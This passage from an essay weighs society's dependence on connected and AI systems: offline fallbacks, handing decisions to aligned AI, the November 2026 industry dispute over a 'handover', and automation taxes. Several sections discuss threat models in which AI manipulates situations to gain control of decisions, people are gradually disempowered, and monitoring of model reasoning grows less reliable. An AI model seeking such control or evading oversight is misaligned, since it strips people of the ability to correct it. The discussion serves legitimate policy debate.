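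Iceland introduced a similar arrangement on the same day. The Central Bank of Iceland's *Offline card payments* (2026) sets a limit of 50,000 krónur per card for necessities, though issuers may allow more. Holders of older cards must activate the function by making a payment with their PIN before the network fails. Denmark and Norway already had similar systems in March 2025 or expected them soon, according to NoCash's *Sweden’s Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* (2025).

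Households can also reduce their dependence for a few days by storing supplies. The European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages people in the European Union to keep enough essentials to last at least 72 hours. That gives emergency services time to help those who can't manage alone, but 72 hours is much shorter than the disruptions some governments now ask infrastructure companies to prepare for.

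Australia set the most demanding target. In its 2025 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate asked operators to be able to cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. It also asked them to be able to rebuild those systems completely, using tested offline backups and spare equipment stored nearby. The main concern is that foreign states may already have broken into these networks and be waiting for a conflict to cause damage.

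The United States followed in May 2026, when CISA told operators to plan to work in isolation for "weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It told them to assume that in a conflict, telephone, internet and supplier connections would be unreliable and attackers would already have some access to their control systems. It also told them to practise replacing equipment and changing to manual control. CISA has begun assessing companies' ability to do this, but the regional offices that do much of the work have lost many staff.

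Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in October 2025 that every organisation, down to the local coffee shop, should plan how to keep going without its computer systems (Griffin 2025, in The Independent). In 2026, the British, American, Canadian and New Zealand agencies backed Australia's more detailed guide to isolation, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems*.

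That guide recommends isolation in stages. In its example, a fictional electricity transmission company begins by blocking remote workers from its control systems. It then blocks remote access from inside its own buildings, cuts the link between its office and control networks, drops its less important connections to other utilities, and finally isolates itself completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each step. The early steps have small drawbacks, so a weak warning can justify them.

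None of this guidance is law in itself. The Australian Signals Directorate explains that even its "must" statements are best practice, and tells operators to check their legal duties separately. In *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) nonetheless sees an emerging expectation that American operators be able to work while disconnected. But a company that bears a tenth of the loss may ignore an expectation that the law doesn't enforce.

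The US Federal Aviation Administration has been closing many of its ground-based radio beacons as aircraft turn to satellite navigation, but it is keeping a smaller network as a fallback. If satellite signals fail, pilots with the right equipment can use the beacons to reach a suitable airport and land. The smaller network costs less than the full one but gives pilots fewer routes.

Some Swiss cantons treat the matter as one of individual rights. Geneva's parliament passed an amendment that adds a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitution, which includes a right to a life offline (*une vie hors ligne*), according to the Canton of Geneva's *Loi constitutionnelle modifiant la constitution de la République et canton de Genève* (2022). The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel enshrines the right to digital integrity* (2024) reported that 91.51% of voters in Neuchâtel approved a similar right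 in November 2024, on a turnout of under 29%. Swissinfo explains that, in practice, the offline right guarantees that state services can never become entirely digital.

Voters in Valais, however, rejected a similar proposal in March 2024, according to The Swiss Times' *Neuchâtel votes on the right to digital integrity*. In Zurich, an initiative for a right to digital integrity won only about a quarter of the vote, and voters also rejected a milder alternative, according to Immo Invest's *Zurich readjusts housing and transport policy*.

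The Swiss right was designed for people who can't or don't want to use digital services, rather than for outages, but it could still make a good fallback. Officials who serve people at a counter every week stay in practice at working without the digital system, and they will quickly notice if the paper forms have run out. A small counter would struggle, though, if everyone in the canton needed it on the same morning.

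### Cost, disuse and false assurance

Critics object first to the cost. Standby staff, spare parts and drills produce nothing in most years, and a hospital that pays for them has less to spend on patients. Supporters reply that a society doesn't need a backup for everything. The Australian Signals Directorate starts from the minimum set of systems that a critical service needs, and Sweden's cash law covers food and medicine but not restaurant meals. Preparation can help in storms and accidents as well as attacks. Even so, some fallbacks will cost more than they save, particularly where outages are short and customers can wait.

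Disuse is a harder problem. A fallback can decay in several places at once, as cash has in Sweden. RTÉ reported that many Swedes had not handled banknotes in years and that most bank branches had stopped accepting or paying out cash. Each loss makes others more likely, since shops, for example, have little reason to keep change for customers who don't carry notes.

Advocates answer that people should use the fallback regularly, even when the main system works. The Riksbank's advice to pay with cash from time to time follows this principle, as does Bainbridge's proposal that operators take manual control during each shift. Workers may welcome the practice. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. The managers presumably wanted to avoid losing efficiency, which is a drawback of regular manual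 use. Routine use also prepares people mainly for routine conditions, so they still need simulators or drills for rare, difficult cases.

A fallback that exists only on paper can also give false assurance. Swedish banks must ensure that their customers can withdraw cash, and in December 2025 ICA supermarkets made up just under 41% of the withdrawal points that banks counted towards this duty. But according to the Riksbank, only customers of ICA Banken and Swedbank can withdraw money there. The official count therefore overstates access to cash for customers of other banks.

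Believing in a fallback that doesn't exist can do more damage than knowing there is none. Suppose officials think that stopping a system will cause a loss of 100, when the real loss will be 500. When the alarm that is right 20% of the time sounds, they switch the system off. They lose 500, whereas leaving it on would have had an expected loss of 200, so their mistaken belief in the fallback adds 300 to their expected loss.

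The remedy is to test the fallback under realistic conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating all vital systems together from time to time, because testing only some of them may miss something they all need. Such a test can interrupt the service, so operators have a reason to keep it short, but a short test won't reveal everything that could go wrong over three months. For example, isolated computers miss security updates, and staff who carry data to them on portable drives may bring in malicious software.

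Operators can therefore rarely prove that a fallback will perform exactly as planned, but they may not need to. For the alarm that is right 20% of the time, stopping is better whenever it costs less than 200. A fallback expected to cut the cost to 100 can therefore perform somewhat worse than planned and still justify the shutdown. Officials need good evidence that the cost will stay below 200 for as long as the system may have to be off.

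## The case for accepting dependence

Most people could not make their own clothes, medicines or electricity, and they live far better than people who had to do without them. Those who accept dependence on connected machines see it as the latest case of people giving up self-sufficiency and getting much more in return. They would rather make the machines reliable than prepare to live without them.

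### Depending on strangers

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. Ten workers who split the job could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith doubted that an untrained worker could make 20 a day alone. To get the higher output, each worker had to rely on the other nine to finish a pin.

Leonard Read, an American advocate of free markets, extended the idea in his essay "I, Pencil" (1958). He argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because the work includes felling cedar, mining graphite, smelting metal and many other jobs. Loggers and miners cooperate through prices without meeting. However, people who run out of pencils can use pens, so Read's example shows that ignorance is harmless when a product has many makers and easy substitutes.

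The philosopher A. N. Whitehead wrote in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. He was discussing algebraic notation, which saves mathematicians from reasoning through every step. He compared deliberate thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times in a battle. On this view, someone who turns on a tap without thinking about water treatment has more attention left for other things. But most people couldn't run a water supply themselves, whereas mathematicians can usually work through the steps that notation lets them skip.

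Societies already depend almost completely on some systems. Cities need electricity to pump and treat their water. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and food, estimated in *Enriching the Earth* (2001) that about 40% of humanity owed its survival to synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. No fallback could replace that fertiliser for long. Societies have usually responded by making such systems reliable. Electricity companies, for instance, commonly plan their grids so that losing any one large component doesn't cut customers off.

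Andrew Ng applies the same reasoning to computers. In the interview published by Stanford eCorner, he expected dependence on technology to keep growing for a while. When asked whether this relationship might one day change in kind as well as degree, he said that as an engineer he did not know how to discuss such a vague idea.

Smith was more worried about what specialisation does to people. Later in *The Wealth of Nations*, he warned that a worker who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of using his mind. He still thought the division of labour was worth having, but he wanted the state to support basic schooling to remedy this harm.

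### Duplicating everything would waste resources

People who accept dependence argue that the older way of doing a job usually can't support a society built around the newer one. If a practised worker could make 100 pins a day alone, going back to solitary work would produce only about 2% of the workshop's output. Workers could keep up the skill with little practice, perhaps one day in fifty, but if they had to rely on it, their customers would have hardly any pins.

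Sharing spare capacity is also much cheaper than giving each power station its own backup. If a region has ten equal stations, an eleventh can cover the failure of any one of them. That adds 10% to the region's capacity, whereas a backup for each station would add 100%.

Each further backup also prevents less downtime than the one before. The table assumes that the main system and each backup are out of action 1% of the time, and that their failures are unrelated.

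| Backups | Expected time without service per year | Time saved by the last backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 days | None |
| One | 53 minutes | 3.6 days |
| Two | 32 seconds | 52 minutes |

If both backups cost the same, the second is a much worse purchase than the first. A society that bought two backups for everything would have less money for hospitals, schools and the main systems.

These are good arguments against duplicating everything, but most advocates of fallbacks want only a minimum service for essentials. The arithmetic also supports a first backup, as long as it doesn't share a weakness with the main system. The eleventh power station, for example, is no help if a storm stops three stations at once.

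### Reliability and competition instead of an off switch

Electricity and clean water systems do most of their harm when they stop. The harm from leaving them on (H) is usually small, and the cost of stopping them (C) is enormous. An off switch for the whole system would therefore rarely be worth using, while every improvement in reliability helps all its customers. Competing suppliers add protection because customers can leave a bad supplier, and others can take over if one fails.

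Greater reliability can nevertheless make long outages more harmful and shutdowns harder to justify. Suppose a service fails on four days a year, and each day without it does its users 10 units of harm. Engineers cut the failures to one day every two and a half years. Users then drop their alternatives, and the harm from a day without the service rises to 50 units. They are still better off on average, because their expected harm falls from 40 units a year to 20. But a week-long outage now does 350 units of harm instead of 70. Switching the service off for a day to prevent a possible harm of 1,000 units is now justified only if the chance of that harm is above 5%, up from 1%.

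Competition works better alongside an off switch than in place of one. If five companies provide a service and have spare capacity, a regulator can stop one of them with modest disruption, whereas stopping a monopoly would deprive everyone of the service. This depends on real differences between the suppliers, which rival services built on the same AI model would lack.

Reliable systems also have many off switches. Circuit breakers disconnect a faulty line so that the rest of the grid can keep running, and they do it thousands of times more often than anyone shuts down a whole grid. The strongest form of the claim is therefore that societies should be able to stop parts of an essential system but will seldom gain by stopping all of it. That makes sense if the fault lies in one part, but not if every part is running as designed and the design itself is harmful.

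### Losing power without losing out

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* also question whether a loss of relative power would hurt people. One reader of the paper compared humanity with the aristocracy after industrialisation. Aristocrats lost influence to manufacturers, professionals and eventually voters, but many still lived comfortably because the economy was growing and others could gain without making them poorer. The rest of the population, who were the majority, gained a great deal. The reader suggested that people could likewise prosper alongside more powerful AI systems by trading with them and living on property, as many pensioners do now.

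A simple calculation shows how that could work. Suppose a constant population owns 90% of the world's wealth and AI systems own 10%. This would require laws that let AI systems own property. People earn 3% a year on their wealth, AI systems earn 6%, and both reinvest all of it. After about 77 years the AI systems own half of the world's wealth, but people are nearly ten times as rich as they were at the start. After 200 years people are about 370 times as rich as at the start and own less than 3% of the world's wealth.

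Whether people in this example are better off depends on prices. If AI systems wanted the same land and energy as people, they could bid up the cost of food and housing faster than 3% a year. People could then buy less of what they need, even though they owned more. Tom Davidson would reply that people could have AI invest for them and earn the higher return too, which would keep their share from shrinking.

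The comparison also depends on people keeping their property rights after they lose power. British aristocrats mostly did, though falling farm incomes and inheritance taxes forced many to sell land. Russian aristocrats lost their estates in the 1917 revolution, and many died or fled. In Britain, the people who gained power mostly accepted laws that protected those who were losing it. Economic growth doesn't explain the difference between the two countries.

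Would more powerful AI systems accept such laws? The reader answered that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet doesn't live in constant fear of it, because the law offers protection. A critic responded that chimpanzees could not have drawn up a law to keep humans out of their habitat. The critic's argument is stronger if AI systems don't need people, since individuals can rely on the law partly because those who uphold it need its protection too. But aligned AI systems may uphold the law because they care about people or follow human instructions.

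The gains to everyone else are the most persuasive part of the aristocratic example, and the hardest to apply to AI. The millions who gained from industrialisation had lives that could go well or badly. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI systems, and Ng said he knew of no test for consciousness. If AI systems have no experiences, their gains can't make up for what people lose.

### Letting aligned AI decide

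A stronger argument for dependence is that people should let AI make some decisions as well as carry out work, because it would decide better. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson calls people selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI could improve on them in every respect. If so, refusing to hand over control to such AI could be a grave mistake. He expects that people will reasonably come to see human decision-making as inefficient or risky, and compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

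Davidson's claim depends on strong evidence that the AI is deeply aligned, which he thinks requires more than not trying to kill everyone. He cares less about who makes decisions than about whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted. He even suggests that handing over decisions could increase people's effective control, since capable AI might be better than they are at bringing about what they want. To address problems of oversight, he proposes that everyone have an AI to represent their political interests.

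The comparison with a child leaves out some of what makes parents' authority acceptable. Children grow up and make their own decisions, and other adults can step in if a parent abuses them. Adults also have rights that don't depend on good judgement. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right to recommend it. Davidson could reply that aligned AI would respect such refusals. People would then keep some decisions, but they would still need a way to tell whether the AI was aligned.

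Both sides often use self-driving cars as an example. Supporters of handing over decisions reason that once statistics show the cars to be safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from the same example but argues that as AI becomes better at making decisions, people will give it most of them. AI may also manipulate situations to gain control of decisions that nobody meant to give it. In this argument, people then lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human standards.

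Davidson's view differs from this argument mainly at the last step. Losing day-to-day control need not lead to a bad future if AI systems are aligned, but if they aren't, the early successes with driving may encourage people to trust them with decisions whose failures are harder to notice.

### The dispute of November 2026

Some people in the AI industry expect a handover without wanting one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he told a Harvard audience in October 2026 that it rests on a shared intuition that the change is inevitable, not on agreement that it is good, and urged listeners to reject the consensus.

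OpenAI published Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, which gives only his own views. In it, he imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and decide how to spend money. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong reason to stop interfering. Ball thinks people might benefit greatly if the machines held them in high regard, but that they might also become irrelevant, or a few might hold extraordinary power over the rest.

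On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, went further. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. They said some employees agree that people will eventually give authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and often should, as long as the handover is safe. These employees reportedly reason that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

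Mills connected this view with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. But Mills also quoted Amodei as saying that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

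Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that he wanted people to have agency over the future. He said it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to tell people that they must lose all control in exchange for a cure for cancer. He also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

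The same day, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that it was absurd to suggest he did. He pointed out that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted the claim, but thought that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He applied the same argument to government by AI, which he called a terrible idea.

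He accused the article of confusing government by AI with AI that does particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said he had mixed views on automating tasks. More automation would save many lives, but he saw reasons to limit it where AI builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision, or where people lose their jobs too quickly to adapt. He also said people may simply prefer to do some things themselves. In his view, other AI companies sold similar products and faced the same choices, while some of their leaders repeated slogans about human control. Axios stood by its report.

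The public positions are therefore closer than the quarrel suggests. Wang, Altman and Amodei all reject government by AI, and their companies all sell increasingly autonomous AI. The Straits Times noted that in his post, Amodei did not address his earlier remarks or say exactly what limits there should be on AI building AI. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects more broadly that a democratic process would begin by asking the public whether to build such powerful AI at all.

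Amodei's distinction is useful, but AI systems that each perform a single task can together do the work of government. Suppose one system drafts a benefits law, another estimates its cost, a third decides who qualifies and a fourth hears appeals, while a minister signs the law. People still govern if the minister and the courts can understand the important choices and change them. If they can only approve what the systems produce, the minister's signature gives people little control.

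In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another reason to treat such decisions differently from driving. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote in their first tests. Anyone can count crashes, but people disagree about what a good benefits law would achieve, so a good safety record on the road is weak evidence about whether AI should write such a law.

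Kapoor and colleagues call advanced AI transformative, and criticise people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They expect the pace of AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by progress in AI itself. For instance, faster drug discovery will help patients less if clinical trials still take years, so they want to ask how trials could become faster too. They regard alignment as only one of many defences against AI's risks. They think resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures, is the most neglected defence and should become central. Their position combines enthusiasm for using AI with much of the case for fallbacks.

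### Is AI like electricity?

Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They described AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and expected controlling it to become a growing part of people's jobs. If they are right, the long record of living safely with electricity is some reason to accept dependence on AI.

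The main objection is that electricity doesn't decide anything, and people understand it well enough to repair it. An engineer can trace a power cut to a broken transformer and replace it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that modern AI is "grown more than designed" and that the company doesn't fully understand it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI 'An Alien Mind'* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that he also acknowledged that one of the company's main safety methods, reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, was becoming less reliable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had also described AI as grown more than made.

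Older systems can also be hard to understand. Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an opinion column, points to essential services that run on old, incompletely documented code that almost nobody can still read. But a programmer with enough time can usually work out what a line of old code does, whereas nobody can yet read a large AI model in the same way. The column also warns that AI systems are now helping to update the old code, which could leave even fewer people able to understand it.

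Machines were already making decisions before AI. Protective equipment on a power grid decides within a fraction of a second whether to disconnect a line, following rules that engineers chose and can test one at a time. An AI model that only forecasts electricity demand may be more like that equipment than like a minister. The objection is strongest when a model learns for itself how to weigh different factors and people act on its conclusions without checking them.

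Defenders of dependence can also point out that people already trust decision-makers they can't inspect. Nobody can read a surgeon's brain, and most patients couldn't judge the surgeon's reasoning, so they rely on training, professional rules, the courts and second opinions. AI has an advantage over surgeons in that testers can try a model on thousands of cases before a hospital uses it. But a second opinion is valuable because another surgeon is likely to make different mistakes, while another copy of the same model will tend to repeat the first one's. A model also can't be sued or struck off as a surgeon can.

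Electricity is also safer to depend on because people can see when it fails. When a hospital loses power, the staff know within seconds. If its AI consistently underestimates how badly one group of patients needs intensive care, the wards may run smoothly for months while people die who could have lived. Preventing outages in that system would only let it make more of the same decisions.

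## The case for limiting how much work is automated

The main economic reason for limiting automation is that a machine can be good enough to replace workers but not to make up for the wages they lose. This argument applies even if the machines work reliably and stay under human control. Supporters of limits also fear that people who are no longer needed at work will lose their bargaining power, and some think work is good for people whatever it pays.

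### How automation can lower wages

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe an economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. When a machine takes over a task, the labour share falls because people now earn money from fewer tasks. This is the displacement effect. Automation also makes production cheaper, so the economy grows and employers want more workers for the remaining tasks, which is the productivity effect. Technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. The outcome for workers depends on all three, because

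total wages = labour share × total output.

Suppose an economy has an output of 1,000 and spends 1% of it on each of 100 tasks. People do 60 of the tasks and machines do 40, so people earn 600. The numbers of workers and machines stay fixed, and workers who lose one task move to the others.

A new machine then takes over one of the 60 human tasks because it costs 5% less than a worker. Output barely rises, because the saving is small and affects only a hundredth of the economy. But workers now earn 59% of output instead of 60%, and that smaller share is split among the same number of them.

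| | Output | Labour share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Machine costs 5% less than a worker | 1,000.3 | 59% | 590 |
| Machine costs 90% less than a worker | 1,023 | 59% | 604 |

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the middle case "so-so automation" and give self-service checkouts and automated telephone menus as examples. Workers lose about 10 and the machines' owners gain about 10, so society as a whole gains almost nothing. A much better machine would take over the same task and still leave workers slightly better off. In this example, wages rise only if the machine is more than about 80% cheaper than the worker.

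New tasks can reverse the loss. If people gain one task and machines lose one, people's share returns to 60%. Wages can also recover if companies build more machines and output grows, but the example rules this out by keeping the number of machines fixed.

New work has appeared on a large scale before. Erik Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022) reports that 60% of people work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that displacement had sped up over the three decades before their study, especially in manufacturing, while the creation of new tasks and productivity growth had both slowed. Together these changes accounted for slower employment growth.

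Companies may also automate too much because they don't bear all the costs. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas point out that workers are also customers, and they model several identical companies selling to the same market. Suppose a worker earns 100 and AI does the same job for 30, saving the company 70. The worker replaces 30 of the lost pay from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If it has ten companies, the one that laid off the worker loses only 3.5 of that, and its competitors lose the rest.

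Each company therefore gains 66.5 from automating the job, before the cost of fitting AI into its operations, while the industry as a whole gains only 35. Companies keep automating until the cost of fitting in AI equals their own gain, so they automate nearly twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. They do so even if every manager understands the problem, because holding back alone would only help competitors.

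The model's weak point is that it measures the loss in wages and profits but not what customers gain when prices fall. In its basic form, it also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that relaxing this assumption shrinks the problem but does not remove it.

### Losing bargaining power

When a company can't operate without its workers, they can insist on a share of what it earns. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, argues that AI designed to imitate people takes this power away. Much of the knowledge a business needs has always been in its employees' heads, where the business could not own it. Once that knowledge is in a machine, the business can own it, copy it and do without the employees.

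A fully automated society could still pay everyone a generous income, but Kulveit and colleagues also warn that people whose work nobody needed would struggle to defend that income. Brynjolfsson is mainly concerned that a rich minority would use its wealth to gain political power and keep everyone else in that position. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's.

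He cites free trade as a warning. Economists expected trade to make countries richer and proposed that the winners compensate the losers. In his account, the winners became more powerful and failed to do so.

Brynjolfsson wants more augmentation, meaning technology that helps people do things they could not do before. He imagines engineers in ancient Greece who automate every job of their time. The Greeks would have unlimited leisure and unlimited supplies of the goods and services they already had, such as clay pots and bloodletting. But they would live far worse than people do today, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. He wants to remove the incentives that favour replacing people over augmenting them, but not to slow technology down.

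A tool that augments one worker can still replace another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe an AI programming tool that lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five. Nobody has to lose a job if customers then want five times as much software, but three of the five do if customers want only twice as much. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and the number of pilots grew because people flew so much more. Brynjolfsson admits that such past experience doesn't guarantee the same result with AI.

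### Steering technology

Governments could try to influence which machines companies invent, as well as how many they use. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2026) argue that an invention is better for workers if it makes people more productive instead of replacing them, if the workers who benefit are relatively poor, and if labour receives a large share of the income from the goods involved.

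In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts two uses of AI. Self-driving vehicles could eliminate millions of driving jobs and offer those drivers little in return, while a headset that guides less-skilled workers through a complicated repair could let them do better-paid work. Governments could encourage inventions like the headset by taxing labour less, or by requiring applicants for research grants to assess the effect on workers. Employees with a say in company decisions could also push for such inventions.

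Steering a technology requires predicting how people will use it, which is hard. A headset that guides repair workers, for example, might record thousands of repairs, and a company could use the recordings to train a robot that replaces those workers.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the benefits of steering grow at first as machines reduce the value of labour, then shrink once that value has fallen far enough. From then on, governments do better to redistribute income. Korinek suggests a universal income that starts small and grows automatically with income from sources other than work. He sees steering as a way to gain time to build such institutions.

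This plan may have a problem, because Brynjolfsson expects people who live on a universal income to have little bargaining power. Extra time helps only if people use it to secure their income while they can still strike and employers still need them.

### Work as more than a source of income

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. It warns of the threat to employment, according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*. Popes have written about labour in encyclicals, which are letters setting out Catholic teaching, since Leo XIII defended fair wages and workers' associations in *Rerum Novarum* (1891). John Paul II argued in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that work has dignity because a person does it, whatever it produces, and that people develop themselves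 through it. If that is right, government payments to displaced workers replace only part of what they lost.

Korinek makes a similar but secular argument that jobs give people identity, status and friends as well as pay. He expects these benefits to matter more, compared with pay, as societies grow richer.

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in refugee camps in Bangladesh that gives this view some support. The researchers randomly assigned 745 people to receive work, cash of equal value, or neither. Work improved psychological well-being substantially more than cash did, and 66% of those given work were willing to continue for a time without pay. But refugees in a camp have few other ways to fill a day. People in a rich city might find the same benefits in study, sport or looking after relatives, as many retired people do.

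The argument supports keeping enough worthwhile work for people who want it. It is a weaker reason to keep any particular job, especially a dangerous or tedious one.

### Taxes on automation

A tax on automation makes machines more expensive, so companies keep workers in jobs where the machine was only slightly cheaper. Many supporters see it as correcting a bias in existing taxes. Brynjolfsson compares two American companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both pay corporate tax, but the first also pays payroll taxes, and its employees pay income tax.

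This bias can make so-so automation profitable even when it wastes resources. Suppose a company pays 125 for a worker, including 25 in tax, and 120 for a machine, including 5 in tax. The company saves 5 by buying the machine. But the machine uses 115 of resources to do work a person would have done for 100, so society loses 15 unless the worker finds something more valuable to do.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models an economy in which robots replace routine workers and make everyone else more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it knows only what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it helped everyone on a routine worker's income, some higher-paid people would work fewer hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the gap in hourly pay between routine workers and others, which makes this less tempting and lets the government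 give routine workers more.

In the paper's 2020 revision, the best tax in a version of the model that matches the United States is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade, 0.6% in the third and zero after that. Older routine workers can't change occupation, so they need protection until they retire, while young people can still choose other work and should have a reason to do so. This conclusion depends on young people having other work to choose, and they may have no safer option if AI takes over non-routine jobs too.

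Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, estimated the best tax on robots from measurements of how robots had changed wages at different levels of income. Their estimate was between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. One study they used found that in the United States from 1990 to 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot may do less to increase inequality. Evidence about factory robots may not apply to AI that can write, program and answer telephones.

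Even a small tax could stop some so-so automation. If a worker costs 100 and a machine 98, a tax of 3.7% raises the machine's cost to almost 102, so the company keeps the worker. If the machine costs 30, the tax raises its cost to about 31, and the company still automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas arrive at a far larger tax because they want to correct a different problem, which is that companies reduce one another's sales when they lay off workers who are also customers. In the example with ten companies, their tax would be 31.5 per job, more than doubling the cost of the AI.

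Members of the US Congress have proposed several taxes on automation since 2025. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a "robot tax" on large corporations that replace workers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025). In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill to tax tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*, and the money would pay for jobs. The bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, would also set up a Work Protection Administration. Casar prefers taxing tokens to taxing profits because companies may lay people off before their AI suppliers make any money.

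Senator Mark Kelly's bill of September 2026 combines a tax on AI use with a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue and a 50% tax on excess profits. It would pay for retraining, among other things, through a fund that Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes as focused on labour. Bill Gates has also called for taxes on tokens and robots. Fortune (2026) reported that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10% on his company's token use. Common Dreams considered new AI taxes unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled the federal government.

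Part of Gates's argument is that governments will need to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. Rebelo and colleagues disagree, because in their model automation raises output and total tax revenue.

Opponents say that taxing automation would slow innovation and make American companies less competitive (Reason, *Democrats Are Proposing a 'Robot Tax' To Save Jobs From AI*, 2025). Deciding what to tax is also hard. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative policy institute, asked what counts as one robot or one token. If tokens were taxed, companies could redesign their systems to process the same text in fewer, larger tokens.

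A token tax also treats augmentation and replacement alike. A doctor who uses AI to check a diagnosis pays the same tax per token as a company that uses it to replace its support staff. Representative Sara Jacobs, who introduced the bill with Representative Greg Casar, wants AI to augment workers instead of replacing them, according to a statement from Casar's office. The tax alone would not achieve that, although spending the revenue on jobs might help. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that revenue can also pay for regulators to enforce other rules.

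### Staffing rules, union contracts and reserved jobs

A staffing rule sets how many people must be present, regardless of what machines can do. In 2025 Long Beach, California, began requiring large food and pharmacy stores to have at least one employee for every three self-service checkouts. The rule reduces the savings from the machines, and some supermarkets responded by closing their self-service lanes. Supporters also wanted to reduce theft and protect staff from violence.

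Staffing rules preserve jobs more reliably than they preserve skills. If a rule keeps someone beside a machine that does all the work, that person loses skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge described in operators who mostly watch, and may be little help when the machine stops.

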